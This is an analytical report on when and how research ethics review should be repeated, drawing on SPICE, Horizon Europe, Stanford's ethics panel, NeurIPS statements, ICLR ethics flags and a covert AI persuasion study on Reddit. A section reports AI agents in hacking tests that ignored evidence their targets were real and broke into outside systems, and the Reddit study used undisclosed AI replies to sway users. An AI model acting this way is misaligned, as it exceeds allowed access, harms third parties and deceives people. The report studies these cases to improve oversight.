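That November, Phil Macnaghten and Richard Owen reviewed the process in *Nature*. They thought that the framework should have existed before anyone conceived the project, that the team shouldn't have announced a date before meeting the criteria, and that the social research needed resources earlier. Watson broadly agreed but said the team had needed clearer signals that a stage gate was coming. But Peter Cox, who directed the 2010 workshop, recalled that the gate was part of the arrangement when SPICE was set up. Either way, the best-known checkpoint in this field began as a post-hoc review, because the team had already designed the experiment it was meant to examine.

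In May 2012 the partners agreed to cancel the test. Watson (2012), in *Testbed news*, gave his personal reasons. There were no international rules for such experiments, and he thought a demonstration of the technology was somewhat premature, though many of his colleagues disagreed. A patent application on the delivery method had also been filed before anyone proposed SPICE, and most of the team heard about it only a year into the project. Resolving these issues would take time, and the test was losing value because its results were meant for computer models that the team was already building, so another postponement would in effect have been a cancellation.

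Physics World's *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled* names the applicants as Peter Davidson, a consultant, and two Cambridge engineers, including Hugh Hunt, who worked on SPICE. Davidson had been a mentor at the workshop that recommended funding the project. He told Cressey that he had stayed out of the discussions of SPICE there and that EPSRC knew he might have intellectual property. Cressey found no suggestion that anyone had acted improperly.

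Hunt put more weight on the delay. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to decision not to launch the 1km balloon*, a collection of scientists' statements, he said that EPSRC hadn't approved the launch and that "we've decided we've had enough of waiting". Cox said in the same collection that the project had never cleared the stage gate, which was reason enough to postpone the test.

The researchers cancelled the test themselves; the panel had not forbidden it. The gate still mattered a good deal, because without it the team might well have flown the balloon before most of its members knew about the patent. The panel deserves little credit for that discovery, since none of its five criteria dealt with financial interests, but its review delayed the flight long enough for somebody to speak up.

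The gate also took time, and a checkpoint without a deadline can end a project without anyone deciding to end it. An American ethics committee that rejects a study must give written reasons, which the researchers can answer. By May 2012 the SPICE team had neither permission nor a refusal it could contest, and its experiment was becoming outdated.

The damage was limited because the gate applied to a single step. The climate modelling, the work on particles and most of the engineering continued, and the Cambridge group switched to flying kites to study how wind affects a string. John Shepherd, who had chaired a Royal Society report on geoengineering, called the balloon "an optional extra". A funder could treat the hospital group in the same way, letting it train and test its model while holding back the money for a trial on the wards.

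A staged checkpoint would be harder to apply to a step that nobody outside the team can see. Unlike launching a balloon over Norfolk, starting a new training run on data the team already holds requires no site, date or budget line, so a funder would hear about it only if the researchers chose to mention it.

### Horizon Europe's sequence of reviews

The SPICE panel dealt with one experiment, while the EU's Horizon Europe programme has put nearly 15,000 projects through a standard sequence of ethics reviews, some before the grant and some during the work. The University of Ljubljana's *Guide on Ethics Appraisal Procedure in Horizon Europe* (2026) describes the sequence for its own researchers.

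It begins with a self-assessment, in which applicants answer yes-or-no questions in ten categories, including personal data, AI and possible misuse of the results. If they answer yes to anything, they must explain the issue and how they will handle it, in two sections of up to 5,000 characters each. The regulation behind the programme requires them to cover all foreseeable issues arising from the project's aims, methods and likely impact, including later effects on society, which they could leave out of an application to an American board. The hospital group would answer yes under both personal data and AI.

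One of the AI questions is whether the system could stigmatise people or discriminate against them. In *Ethics Appraisal Procedure*, a Commission presentation, Fernandez-Ranada (2026) advises applicants to answer with concrete steps from ethics by design, such as checking the algorithm for bias during detailed development. Applicants tend to miss ethics issues. In several thousand proposals cleared with conditions between 2016 and 2019 under the previous programme, Horizon 2020, ethics experts found about twice as many issues as the applicants had.

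The next stage is screening, in which ethics experts read the proposal during or soon after the scientific evaluation. If they find no issues, they clear it. If they find ordinary issues, they flag them for the researchers to deal with under national and European law. The experts can also make clearance conditional, for instance on appointing an outside ethics adviser, and can order a further check once the project is running.

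Proposals with serious or complex issues go on to a full assessment. The general criteria in European Commission slides include a potential to violate fundamental rights or cause significant harm to the public, widespread ethical debate about the research area, and grave doubts about whether the team can manage the risks. The Ljubljana guide's examples include sensitive personal data and AI applications in which people and machines work together. The hospital project would probably qualify because EU law treats health data as sensitive.

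At least four outside experts carry out the assessment before anyone signs the grant agreement. They set requirements for any issues the proposal hasn't dealt with satisfactorily, and they decide whether the project needs an adviser or a later check. A proposal can be refused only through a second assessment, which Fernandez-Ranada says is for exceptional cases in which the experts can't write a suitable list of requirements.

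They may be able to change the research itself, though. The European Research Council, which funds individual scientists through the same programme, says in its *Ethics guidance* that a project's scope, objectives or methodology may have to change in exceptional cases. For the hospital group, that could mean changing its prediction target after applying for the money but before signing for it.

The requirements then go into the grant agreement as deliverables, documents the team owes the funder by a certain date. These are more binding than a promise to a university panel, because a team that misses them breaks a contract. According to the European Commission's *Ethics in Horizon Europe* (2023), the self-assessment also becomes part of the agreement, so even a team the experts cleared without conditions has to do what it said it would. It must keep the relevant papers on file and produce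 them on request.

Some teams get help from an ethics mentor or an ethics adviser. A mentor can be a colleague from the same department and needn't report to anyone. An adviser, or a board of them on larger projects, must come from outside and reports to the funder. The researchers remain responsible for compliance. The Commission disqualifies anyone from being an adviser who helped prepare the proposal or collaborates substantially with the research group. An ethicist who joined the hospital group early enough to question its prediction target could therefore be its mentor but not its independent adviser.

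During the project, the Commission can look again in several ways:

| Procedure | Who carries it out | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics check | The project officer or an ethics officer, sometimes with one or two outside experts | An internal look at documents the team supplies |
| Ethics review | A panel of up to five outside experts | An in-depth assessment, with site visits if needed |
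| Ethics audit | The Commission, under the terms of the grant agreement | An investigation of a substantial breach of ethics, research integrity or the law |

The experts who read the proposal may ask for a check or a review, or a project officer can start one later, for example because a team's documents are unsatisfactory. The European Commission's *Introduction to the Ethics Appraisal Process* lists the possible results, which range from accepting the documents to suspending payments or the whole project. In severe cases, the Commission can reduce or end the grant.

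Finally, every project's ethics report requires researchers to deal with any issue that emerges during the work and to tell the funder about substantial new ones. If the hospital group decided in its second year to add records from a hospital in another country, it would have to get any new approvals required and notify the Commission that it had them. But the group itself would judge whether a new issue was substantial, as it would with amendments to an American board's approval.

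### How many projects face a condition or a check

In its interim evaluation of the programme, the European Commission reports that 90.6% of the 14,969 funded projects with a completed ethics appraisal passed without conditions. The other 1,406 projects (9.4%) had to meet specific conditions. Under Horizon 2020, the experts cleared only 44% without conditions and attached conditions to 55%.

The Commission intended the drop. Under the old rules, ethics issues generally led to contractual requirements, and the Commission wanted to spare the great majority of teams those requirements because their projects raise no serious or complex questions. It thinks the new rules probably caused the drop but can't prove it. Its estimate that 46% of proposals went through a simpler process assumes that projects were as ethically complex as before, which is a generous assumption because so many researchers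 took up AI during that period.

The headline figures don't separate AI projects from the rest. Elsewhere in the evaluation, the Commission estimates that 12% to 17% of Horizon Europe projects use or develop AI, which would be roughly 1,800 to 2,500 of those 14,969. If the experts attached conditions to AI projects at the same rate as to other projects, about 170 to 240 AI projects received them. The rate for AI projects may well have been higher. But even if all 1,406 conditional clearances had gone to AI projects, the lower estimate would leave nearly 400 AI projects without conditions. The true number must be much higher, because the experts also attach conditions to work on embryos, animals and hazardous materials.

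This isn't necessarily alarming, since many of those teams probably use AI for something minor. A condition may also only require the team to appoint an adviser or supply a document, without any later check. Checks during the work seem to be even rarer. In the Marie Skłodowska-Curie actions, which fund researchers' training and mobility, only a tiny share of the proposals that experts screened under Horizon 2020 needed an additional check once the project was running.

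It is unclear whether the experts pick the right projects. The Commission says it can't assess the quality of the appraisals because nobody monitors them. It also says it hasn't noticed an increase in relevant incidents, but this is only mildly reassuring because the people best placed to report an incident are the researchers involved. More than 60% of the grant holders who answered a survey had a positive experience of the new self-assessment, at least to a moderate extent. However, the self-assessment was meant to save them work, so their approval is weak evidence of its effect on the research.

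### Repeated review by ethics committees

Funders can reach only the projects they pay for, so some people want university ethics committees to revisit projects too. The EU is funding CHANGER to work out how. The project began in January 2024 and has been developing new ways for committees to review research. *Challenges and Innovative Changes in Research Ethics Reviews*, from CORDIS, covers its first 18 months.

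Its researchers read the literature and ran interviews and focus groups with experts on ethics review. They concluded that committees lack resources and digital expertise, and that checkbox reviews borrowed from medicine miss dilemmas that change as the research goes on. They then designed five methods. Iterative review is the nearest to a staged checkpoint. The others are consultative review, an embedded ethics adviser, writing ethical scenarios, and two-step informed consent.

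The CHANGER team tried the methods with committee members in workshops in Athens, Coimbra, Bonn and Split. By June 2025 it reported that participants liked them, though it was still preparing a full report on the results, as well as its guidance and online course on AI. The response is encouraging, but people at a workshop can like a method that turns out to be unworkable when forty applications are waiting, and nobody had yet used iterative review to decide whether a real project could continue.

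The CHANGER researchers also found a strong preference for ongoing advice over purely regulatory oversight. This is awkward for supporters of checkpoints, because the power to hold a project back is regulatory. A committee that only offers suggestions every six months is closer to embedded ethics, and a team can likewise ignore it.

Oxford's version would keep the committee's authority. The workshop there recommended trying rolling review on projects that seem likely to change significantly, then evaluating the trial. The evaluators would consider, among other things, whether the university needs a new process, since committees already receive amendments and annual reports. When Kerasidou and colleagues published their account in December 2025, the central committee was still monitoring AI applications to see whether rolling review would be suitable and useful. They report no trial, so they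 have no results showing how well it works.

Choosing which projects get checkpoints may be the hardest part, because somebody has to predict at the start which studies will change, and the ones that cause trouble may be those whose plans looked settled. The register of AI studies that Oxford has been setting up could help. After a few years, the committee could use it to see which kinds of project had changed after approval, which would be better than guessing from the application form.

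Speed would matter too, and the Oxford participants wanted rapid review and advice. If a team changes its method every four months and the committee takes two months to reply, rolling review would keep the team waiting half the time.

Huang and Wittmayer, who study research done together with communities, reach a similar position from outside AI. They propose clearer routes for low-, medium- and high-risk research, with repeated review where the risks evolve, and suggest that a university could start by testing this in one faculty. They also warn that repeated rounds may slow research and overburden staff, and that monitoring every project throughout its life could create a culture of surveillance in which researchers merely comply.

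### Capability thresholds

Developers of the most advanced AI models have set themselves checkpoints called capability thresholds. Each is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which the developer commits to treating its models as more dangerous. Ideally, a threshold applies as soon as the developer expects a model to reach it, because waiting for proof would allow the developer to cross it before assessing the risks. However, the developer usually decides for itself whether a model has reached the threshold, and it has an obvious interest in concluding that the model has not. These checkpoints are therefore much more believable when an outside evaluator can also assess the model's abilities.

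### The cost of checking again

American regulators have already decided that much repeat review isn't worth the effort. The old Common Rule required institutional review boards to re-review every study they oversaw at least once a year. When HHS and the other agencies revised the rule, they dropped this requirement for most minimal-risk research, meaning studies whose risks to participants are no greater than those of daily life. The change covers any study that qualifies for expedited review, in which the chair or an experienced member can approve an application without a full board meeting. A board can still require yearly review of such a study, but it has to record why.

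The agencies' reason was that yearly review of low-risk studies did little to protect anyone and took time that boards and researchers could spend on riskier work. For many studies this is hard to dispute. An annual form confirming that a psychologist is still handing out an approved anonymous questionnaire protects nobody. The same thinking lies behind the Horizon Europe reform. A large system of checkpoints would also often have to be run by the unpaid committee members whom the Ada Lovelace Institute found short of time.

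The hospital project shows where the reasoning goes wrong for AI. If it isn't exempt, it would probably qualify for expedited review, because reusing existing medical records is on the list of eligible research. The board could then approve it once and never look at it again unless the group reported a change or a problem. The project is low-risk in the rule's sense, since the patients whose records it uses are unlikely to suffer much. The people at risk are future patients whom the model may serve badly, and the board isn't supposed to consider the risk to them.

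Supporters of checkpoints can reply that the agencies dropped only scheduled reviews. Researchers must still get approval before they change a study, and boards must still have procedures for reporting unexpected problems that put subjects at risk. Because these requirements apply only when something happens, they add almost no work to a study where nothing changes or goes wrong, such as the psychologist's questionnaire.

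The UK's Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC) already expects something like this. It says in *Ethics reviews* that review and monitoring should be proportionate to risk. The researcher's own institution can approve minor changes, but larger ones go back to the ethics committee. If a later stage of a project needs its own ethics review, that review need only happen before the stage begins. The ESRC also lets applicants budget for review, and it can suspend payments or end a grant if a review leads to changes so great that it can no longer support the project.

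It also sets time limits, which SPICE lacked. Committees should try to answer within a month and, barring circumstances beyond the institution's control, should take no more than 60 days. Suppose the hospital group had to return to its committee three times in a three-year project: before it added a new source of records, before it changed what the model predicts, and before any nurse saw a prediction. The reviews would take up a twelfth of the project at a month each and about a sixth at the 60-day limit, which would matter to a group competing with a rival. The real delay should be shorter, because the team could keep working on everything else while it waited, as most of the SPICE researchers did.

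Changing the type of model wouldn't be on the list, even though the group may do it several times. Leaving it off would keep the committee out of routine engineering, but the committee would miss the occasional change that turns out to matter, such as a switch to a model whose predictions nobody can explain to a doctor.

Proportionate triggers work less well if a funder applies them only to projects that looked risky at the start. In Horizon Europe, the experts decide mostly from the proposal which teams will face a later check, so a project whose risks appear in its second year may be among the 90.6%. It would be safer to apply the same few triggers to every project that builds an AI system for use on people, including those the experts have cleared, and to use the full panel only for projects that set one off.

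Someone other than the researchers also has to be able to tell when that happens. For the hospital group, this could be the hospital instead of the funder. The hospital controls the wards, so it could refuse to show nurses any predictions until it had seen the committee's approval.

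## Can the harms be seen before the work starts?

Supporters of up-front review and supporters of later review disagree first about how much harm people can foresee. If the hospital group could list every harm its model might do before it applied for a grant, later checkpoints would mostly waste time. If it could foresee none, the first review would be a formality. Evidence from grant panels, conference papers and a few troubled projects suggests that people can usually name the kind of harm in advance but often can't say where in the project it will appear.

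### What Stanford's applicants and panellists foresaw

The ESR's staff sort the risks in every proposal, and in the panel's comments on it, into categories. The proposals and comments are written before HAI releases any money. Stanford HAI reports that bias came up in 80% of the projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and the worsening of existing inequities in 60%. Loss of privacy came up in 45%, errors by the tool itself in 34%, leaving affected communities out of the design in 26% and mistakes by users in 23%.

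The percentages show only what people thought of. Stanford HAI doesn't say how many of these harms occurred later, and most would be hard to trace to a single project.

They also combine what the researchers wrote with what the panel added. Bernstein and colleagues separated the two for the 35 seed-grant proposals in the first year. The researchers' most common concern, raised in 18 proposals, was whether their data or participants were representative. They mentioned harm to particular groups in only seven, and panellists added it in 11 more. In 26 of the 35 proposals, the panel raised at least one issue that the researchers had not mentioned.

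The panellists were reading the applicants' own plans, so they had no later information than the applicants did. Someone outside a team can therefore foresee some of the harms the team misses, which is a good argument for outside review at the start. But a panellist asked for comments will usually find something to say. The panel let 18 of those 26 projects through without requiring a reply, so it can't have thought all the new issues were serious.

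### Whether broad categories help

A team learns little about its own project from a risk that comes up in four out of five projects. Anyone could list "bias" as a risk of the hospital group's proposal without reading it. The group needs to know that readmission misses patients who were too ill or too poor to travel, because that gives it a reason to change the target.

The Stanford scholars seem to agree, since they found it more productive to ask how a technology would work in a particular setting than to judge it by itself. When one team proposed an AI tool for diagnosing certain cancers, the discussion covered whether insurers might use it to deny claims and whether it might reproduce known racial and economic disparities in cancer treatment. The team could test for the second problem during the research, but the first depends on what insurers do years later.

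Another team wanted to build models that interpret remote sensing data, such as satellite images, for work on sustainability. It foresaw that the models might perform worse in some parts of the world, and promised to test them globally, with particular attention to Africa. It also foresaw that authoritarian governments might use the models for surveillance, but argued that such governments already had the data they needed, and promised to keep its own work to sustainability. The panellists replied that naming a possible misuse does nothing to prevent it, but they passed the project without asking for a response.

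A broad category of harm can be useful if it leads to a test. In month one, the hospital group can't know that its model will do badly for patients with sparse records, but it can expect that the model will probably do badly for some patients and schedule a comparison of patient groups for month seven. It can't schedule a test of how other people will use the model.

Some Stanford researchers wanted more specific questions. An engineer said the instructions amounted to asking what was wrong with the project, which was hard to answer because it meant poking holes in one's own story. The engineer would have preferred a question such as whether the system discriminated on a protected characteristic. A medical researcher said the hard part was deciding how important a concern was, and that the panel hadn't helped much with that. By 2024 the template included more specific questions, such as whose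 interests a project excluded and what could go wrong if the tool malfunctioned in use.

Examples can also help researchers see harms early. The team behind the toxicity predictor spotted the danger of poisons by reading the sample risks in the ESR's instructions. Its first remedy was to publicise the tool's proper uses and monitor how people used it. It learned that existing guidance was inadequate only after the panel had encouraged stronger measures. A single early review could have recorded the risk and accepted the first remedy without finding that the guidance was inadequate.

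### What conference authors foresaw in 2020

Two teams analysed the impact statements that NeurIPS required in 2020, a much larger sample of what researchers foresee when asked.

For *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. They read the 361 shortest by hand and judged that 185 authors or teams, about 10% of the total, had in effect declined to write one. The share was a quarter for theory papers and 1% for papers on the social aspects of machine learning. The average statement was 169 words long, and the shortest was "Not applicable".

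Ashurst and colleagues also counted synonyms of "positive" and "negative", which appeared on average 4.6 and 3.6 times per statement, respectively. They call this a crude measure. It may understate the difference, because an author can describe a benefit, such as a method that could help hospitals, without using any of the words on the positive list.

In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read 300 statements in random order and sorted passages into themes, stopping when further statements added little. Bias or fairness came up in 24% of the statements, privacy in 19%, the environment in 10% and jobs in 6%. Almost two-thirds mentioned who might be affected, though often only by naming a field such as healthcare. About 10% mentioned when the effects might arrive, rarely in more detail than "immediate"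 or "long-term". Some authors declared that their work had no negative effects.

Many NeurIPS papers are theoretical, and Stanford's 80% for bias includes what the panel noticed, so the gap between that figure and the 24% for NeurIPS doesn't show that NeurIPS authors were careless. A fairer comparison is with what the Stanford applicants wrote themselves. About half of them discussed whether their data or participants were representative, which is still well above 24%, although the two studies defined their themes differently.

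The statements also do not show what researchers can foresee before starting. Nanayakkara and colleagues think most authors wrote them towards the end of the research, because they describe consequences in hindsight and because the conference announced the requirement when much of the work was already well advanced. Having their results should have made the task easier, but in a small survey that both teams cite, most authors had spent less than two hours on the statement. The statements may therefore be thin more because of a lack of effort than because of any limit on foresight.

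The longest statement, at 4,337 words, shows what more effort could produce. It accompanied OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use. Some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on that analysis. Ashurst and colleagues treat it as evidence that some authors took the requirement seriously. The statement came out more than two years before ChatGPT made all three subjects familiar to the public.

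### The Reddit persuasion experiment

In a well-known case from Zurich, reviewers foresaw the main objections, but the study went ahead. The researchers wanted to know whether AI could change people's minds outside a laboratory, so they used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to any reply that makes them reconsider it. From November 2024 to March 2025, accounts run by the researchers posted 1,783 AI-written replies there, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI, and its users had not agreed to take part.

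The team's draft results, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), cover 478 posts. Between 9% and 18% of the AI's replies earned a delta, depending on how the team produced them, compared with about 3% for ordinary users. The researchers told the forum's moderators about the study only after the replies had stopped, and the moderators told the members in April 2025.

The university's ethics committee had seen the proposal a year earlier. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the application was for a project on using AI to reduce polarisation in "value-based political discourse", with four studies, one of which used AI agents in online forums. According to a university statement in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the committee considered that study "exceptionally challenging"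 and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and the researchers broke the forum's rule on AI. The committee had therefore raised consent and compliance with the rules, the subjects of two of the main complaints in 2025, before the experiment began.

The moderators also say that the researchers changed their method during the experiment without consulting the committee again. According to their post, which the AI Incident Database has reproduced as *META* (2025), the committee had authorised "values based arguments", but the researchers switched to personalised and fine-tuned ones.

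The draft partly supports them. It describes three kinds of reply. The first used only the text of the post. The second also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another AI model had guessed from their earlier posts. The third came from a model that the team had trained further on replies that had won deltas. The draft doesn't describe any of the three as based on values, but it doesn't mention a switch either, so the team could have changed its method before posting the first reply. The moderators add that the researchers had cited a provision for group applications, which lets a committee consider several studies before the details of each are settled. If the team used it, the committee may never have seen a precise method. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports the university's position that the lead researcher left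 in September 2024 and began the experiment only afterwards. The committee probably didn't review the method the team eventually used, whenever the team adopted it.

A second review of the Zurich study could have found the problem without any results. The instructions for guessing people's characteristics falsely told the AI model that the users had given informed consent. Anyone who read them and knew the design could have noticed this before the first reply was posted. By contrast, the hospital model's trouble with sparse records can only be found by running experiments. The Zurich study needed another review because its plan had changed, so a rule requiring the committee to review new methods would have been more useful than a review on a fixed date.

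The team did have a researcher check every reply for harm during the work. The replies that passed included some written as if by a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Continuous assessment can miss harms that are obvious to outsiders when the people doing it want the results.

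People also disagreed about what harm the experiment had done. The university told the moderators that risks such as trauma were minimal. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University was more concerned about the forum, whose members might no longer trust that they were talking to people. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis of the AI's replies, argues that the usual rules emphasise individual consent, while an experiment like this one may also violate the shared norms of a community. A committee that considers only the risk to each user could review such a study every month and still miss this kind of harm. The Zurich committee did look beyond individual risk, since it told the researchers to follow the platform's rules.

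A more recent study shows that researchers can study covert persuasion without hiding the research from participants. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), participants gave informed consent after the researchers told them that they might be exposed to persuasive information. The researchers also built a system that alerted them immediately when a conversation turned sensitive or unsafe, so that somebody could step in. They asked for consent to the harms they could foresee and watched for others while the study ran. Ethics offices at Yale and Columbia deemed the study exempt, so the alerts were probably the researchers' own idea.

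### AI agents that got out of their tests

The AI agents that broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026 did so while their developers were testing how well they could hack. Anthropic described four such incidents in an assessment it published in September. Its models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The models discounted signs that their surroundings were real and carried on. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July, and the company called the episode a "warning shot".

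It was easy to foresee that an agent might attack the wrong target, which is why developers isolate hacking tests. But a committee reading Anthropic's plan in advance would have learned that the agents would work in a simulation, and would probably have been reassured. The mistake was in the set-up, which a written proposal doesn't show. Someone could have found it just before the test by trying to reach the internet from inside the supposedly closed system.

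That check would not have shown how the models would behave once they were connected. Developers could suspect that an agent might ignore evidence that its target was real, but they would need to run it to find out. An ethicist who visits every three months can't help during the test, so a person or an automatic monitor has to watch it and be able to stop it. Whether European law requires any of this is still in dispute because of the EU AI Act's research exemptions.

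These cases call for different arrangements. A reader with a different background could help the Stanford applicants at the start, and the Zurich team needed a new review when its method changed. The agent tests needed an equipment inspection and then live monitoring. Regularly scheduled reviews would not have been a good substitute for any of these measures.

### When a second review is worth its cost

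Each further review takes time, so it has to find something useful often enough to justify the expense. A simple rule is to hold it when

p × a × H > C

where p is the chance that the review raises a real concern that earlier reviews missed, a is the chance that the team acts on it, H is the harm the team would then avoid, minus the cost of the change, and C is the cost of the review.

Suppose a second review of the hospital project costs €6,000 in staff time and delay, and the flaw affecting patients with sparse records would do €100,000 worth of harm. Getting better data would take two weeks, two months or ten months of a researcher's time, depending on when the group started. At €80,000 a year, that would cost roughly €3,000, €13,000 or €67,000. All these figures are invented.

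| Time of review | Chance of a new concern (p) | Chance the team acts (a) | Harm avoided, minus the cost of the change (H) | Value of the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 3 | 5% | 80% | €97,000 | €3,880 |
| Month 9 | 25% | 50% | €87,000 | €10,875 |
| Month 30 | 40% | 10% | €33,000 | €1,320 |

Only the review in month nine is worth more than €6,000. In month three the group would gladly fix the flaw, but the experiments that reveal it have hardly begun. By month 30 the flaw is easier to see, but fixing it would take ten months and almost nobody wants to do that. This is a small example of the Collingridge dilemma, though here a review partway through the project is still useful.

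The result depends on the remedy the reviewer proposes, and a late review can be worth its cost if the team can still carry out that remedy cheaply. In month 30, for example, the group could publish a warning about patients with sparse records instead of collecting better data. Suppose the warning would prevent €30,000 worth of harm, after its small cost, and there were a 60% chance that the group would agree to it. The review would then be worth 40% × 60% × €30,000, or €7,200, which is enough to justify it.

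The size of the harm matters too. If a test could cause €10 million of damage to other organisations, a €6,000 review would be worth holding even if it had only a one-in-500 chance of finding a problem and a one-in-three chance that anyone would act on what it found. So it makes sense to inspect the set-up of every hacking test, including those that look routine.

Real estimates would be much less certain than these. It is hard to put a price on a missed phone call to a sick patient, and the patient bears the harm while the university pays for the review. The chance of a new concern isn't well known either. Stanford's figure of 26 projects out of 35 comes from the first outside reading of a plan, so it doesn't show how often a second reading, months later, would find anything more. To measure that, a funder would have to review the same projects twice and record what was new each time.

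The chance that the team acts on the review is also uncertain. If that chance is zero, the review is worth nothing, however many harms the reviewers foresee.

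## Does review change the research?

Two studies come closest to measuring how often research teams act on an ethics review. The ESR's founders asked researchers at Stanford whether the panel had influenced their projects, and Nishi and colleagues compared papers before and after reviewers at the AI conference ICLR had raised an ethics flag. The Stanford figure was 58% and the ICLR figure 17%, but they aren't directly comparable, because the first relies on what researchers reported and the second on changes to papers.

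### What Stanford's researchers reported

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers of the 35 seed-grant projects that the panel reviewed in its first year. Researchers from 23 projects answered, and 58% of respondents said the review had influenced their project's design. The figure was 67% among those the panel had asked to reply to its comments. All respondents were willing to go through the ESR again, although 37% of those who had passed without having to reply would go through it again only if it was compulsory.

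The samples are small. Stanford University gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% for the share of researchers who felt an influence. The percentages fit 26 answers better than 23, which suggests that a few projects sent in more than one. The 67% is even less certain, because the panel had asked only ten seed-grant teams to respond.

The interval also doesn't account for the 12 projects that didn't answer. The share for all 35 projects would be about 38% if the review influenced none of those 12, and about 72% if it influenced all of them.

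The interviews are more useful because "influenced the design" could mean anything from a new research question to an extra sentence in the plan. Interviewers from outside the ESR and HAI faculty talked to 16 researchers from 15 of the projects between December 2020 and February 2021. Four could name something concrete they had changed. Six were too early in their projects to name a change but expected the review to shape the work. Five saw no change, and the last was the researcher who had already collected the data the panel was asking about.

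The biggest change was in an engineering project on well-being in buildings. After the panel reacted strongly, the team began to treat privacy as its main subject and buildings as one application. Bernstein and colleagues count this as a new research question, though the engineer said the team "might flip" its approach and didn't have answers yet. Other changes included how a team worked with local experts and how a team handled privacy and possible misuse.

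Some of the benefit came before the panel had read anything. One engineer's team spent two hours thinking of bad uses for its technology because it didn't want to be embarrassed in front of the panel. Eight interviewees said the process raised issues that were new to them, and six more said it made them think harder about issues they already had in mind. It was the first structured ethics review of this kind for nearly all of them.

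The exchange with the panel didn't always add much. One team would appear among the most engaged because it had to reply more than once, but an engineer on it said the last round felt "a little bit like busy work", since the questions weren't going to change the design.

Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their evaluation. Nobody asked the researchers about their habits before the review, so there is no baseline. A few had applied to the programme because it included an ethics review, and they may have been more inclined than most to value it. The interviewers also told each researcher that a report would go to HAI's executive committee. They promised not to attach names to quotations, but people tend to be polite about a process run for the institute that funds them.

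The evaluation could also be biased in the other direction, because the survey didn't go to the six large projects, such as the AI tutoring one. The panel intervened most in those projects.

A bigger gap is that nobody seems to have checked whether the changes lasted. The panel eventually supported all 41 proposals, but it based its approval on what researchers promised to do. Stanford University's website still reports only the first-year evaluation. In its 2024 letter to the National Science Foundation, Stanford HAI says the process influences both current and future projects, but gives no new figure for how often. A follow-up would be fairly easy, since staff already record the mitigation strategies in every proposal and could compare those in older proposals with the resulting papers.

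### What authors changed after an ethics flag

Nishi and colleagues collected 47,893 submissions to ICLR from 2021 to 2026. They chose ICLR because it publishes every submission and its reviews, whereas NeurIPS and ICML, the other two leading machine-learning conferences, publish rejected papers only if the authors agree.

Reviewers had flagged 2,498 of the submissions, and 1,857 of these were rejected by ICLR or withdrawn. Nishi and colleagues searched an index of scholarly work for later versions. Authors often change a paper's title or add co-authors before resubmitting, so a computer search could only suggest likely matches. The researchers read these one by one and kept 446 pairs, each made up of a submission and its later version.

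Following rejected papers is a demanding test of whether review changes research. Authors have an obvious reason to satisfy reviewers while a paper is under review, but those reviewers have no more say after a rejection. Any change the authors still make is probably one they agree with or expect to need elsewhere.

For each pair, the team found the ethical concern in the original review and compared the relevant parts of the two versions. They sorted the pairs into five categories. In the examples below, a hypothetical reviewer has flagged the hospital group's paper because the model might fail patients who need an interpreter and because anyone could download it.

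| What changed | Papers | Share | What this could mean for the hospital group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing observable | 217 | 49% | The new version ignores the concern |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34% | A new paragraph admits that the model may work badly for these patients |
| Procedures and methods | 57 | 13% | The group tests the model on these patients and limits who can download it |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3% | The group only limits who can download it |
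| Mainly methods | 5 | 1% | The group only tests the model on these patients |

Nishi and colleagues count the last three categories, which cover 76 papers (17%), as changes to the research. The changes included adding safety evaluations, obtaining consent or ethics board approval, removing identifying details and restricting access to data.

Counting every change of wording as no change to the research is defensible but a little harsh. The new warning about patients who need an interpreter protects people if a hospital reads it and has a nurse phone those patients whatever the model predicts. Separating changes of wording from changes to the research also takes judgement. Four people did the coding and met regularly to keep their labels consistent, but they report no measure of how often they agreed.

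### Concessions that disappear

Nishi and colleagues read the complete review histories of 25 of the cases to see what happened between the flag and the next version. Authors often replied to the ethical criticism at length and conceded part of it while the reviewers could still raise their scores. Some of these concessions were missing from the paper after it was rejected. For example, the hospital group might promise a reviewer that it will test its model on patients who need an interpreter, get rejected, and submit the paper to another conference without the test. The reviewers there may never learn of the promise.

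The authors may have been sincere. In most of the 25 cases, only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, and the rest discussed technical problems. In at least one case, the reviewer who stressed ethics gave the paper a 6 while the others gave it a 4 or 5. An author who wants a better result next time has good reason to start with the criticisms that lowered the score most. Several authors also thought the reviewer who raised the ethical concern had misunderstood how their field works.

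The researchers invited authors from all 25 papers to an interview, and three accepted. One described the revisions as "mostly metric based", meaning extra tables and measurements. Another had rewritten the introduction and abstract but not changed the methods, and saw review as closer to a "coin flip" than a reason to do different research.

The third author's team cut a part of the paper that reviewers disliked, rewrote the introduction for computer scientists and recruited 5,000 people for another round of data labelling. That is a lot of new research, yet the author thought the central criticism had been about presentation. So even when a paper's methods change after a flag, the flag may not be the reason. Nishi and colleagues acknowledge that three interviews are far too few to show how common these attitudes are.

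### How far to trust the 17%

Nishi and colleagues could not count projects that stopped. They found no confirmed later version for 1,411 of the 1,857 rejected or withdrawn papers. Most of these researchers probably moved on for ordinary reasons or published something the search missed. But if a flag persuaded one in twenty of them to give up a harmful project, that would add about 71 cases in which review changed the research and raise their share from 17% to 28%.

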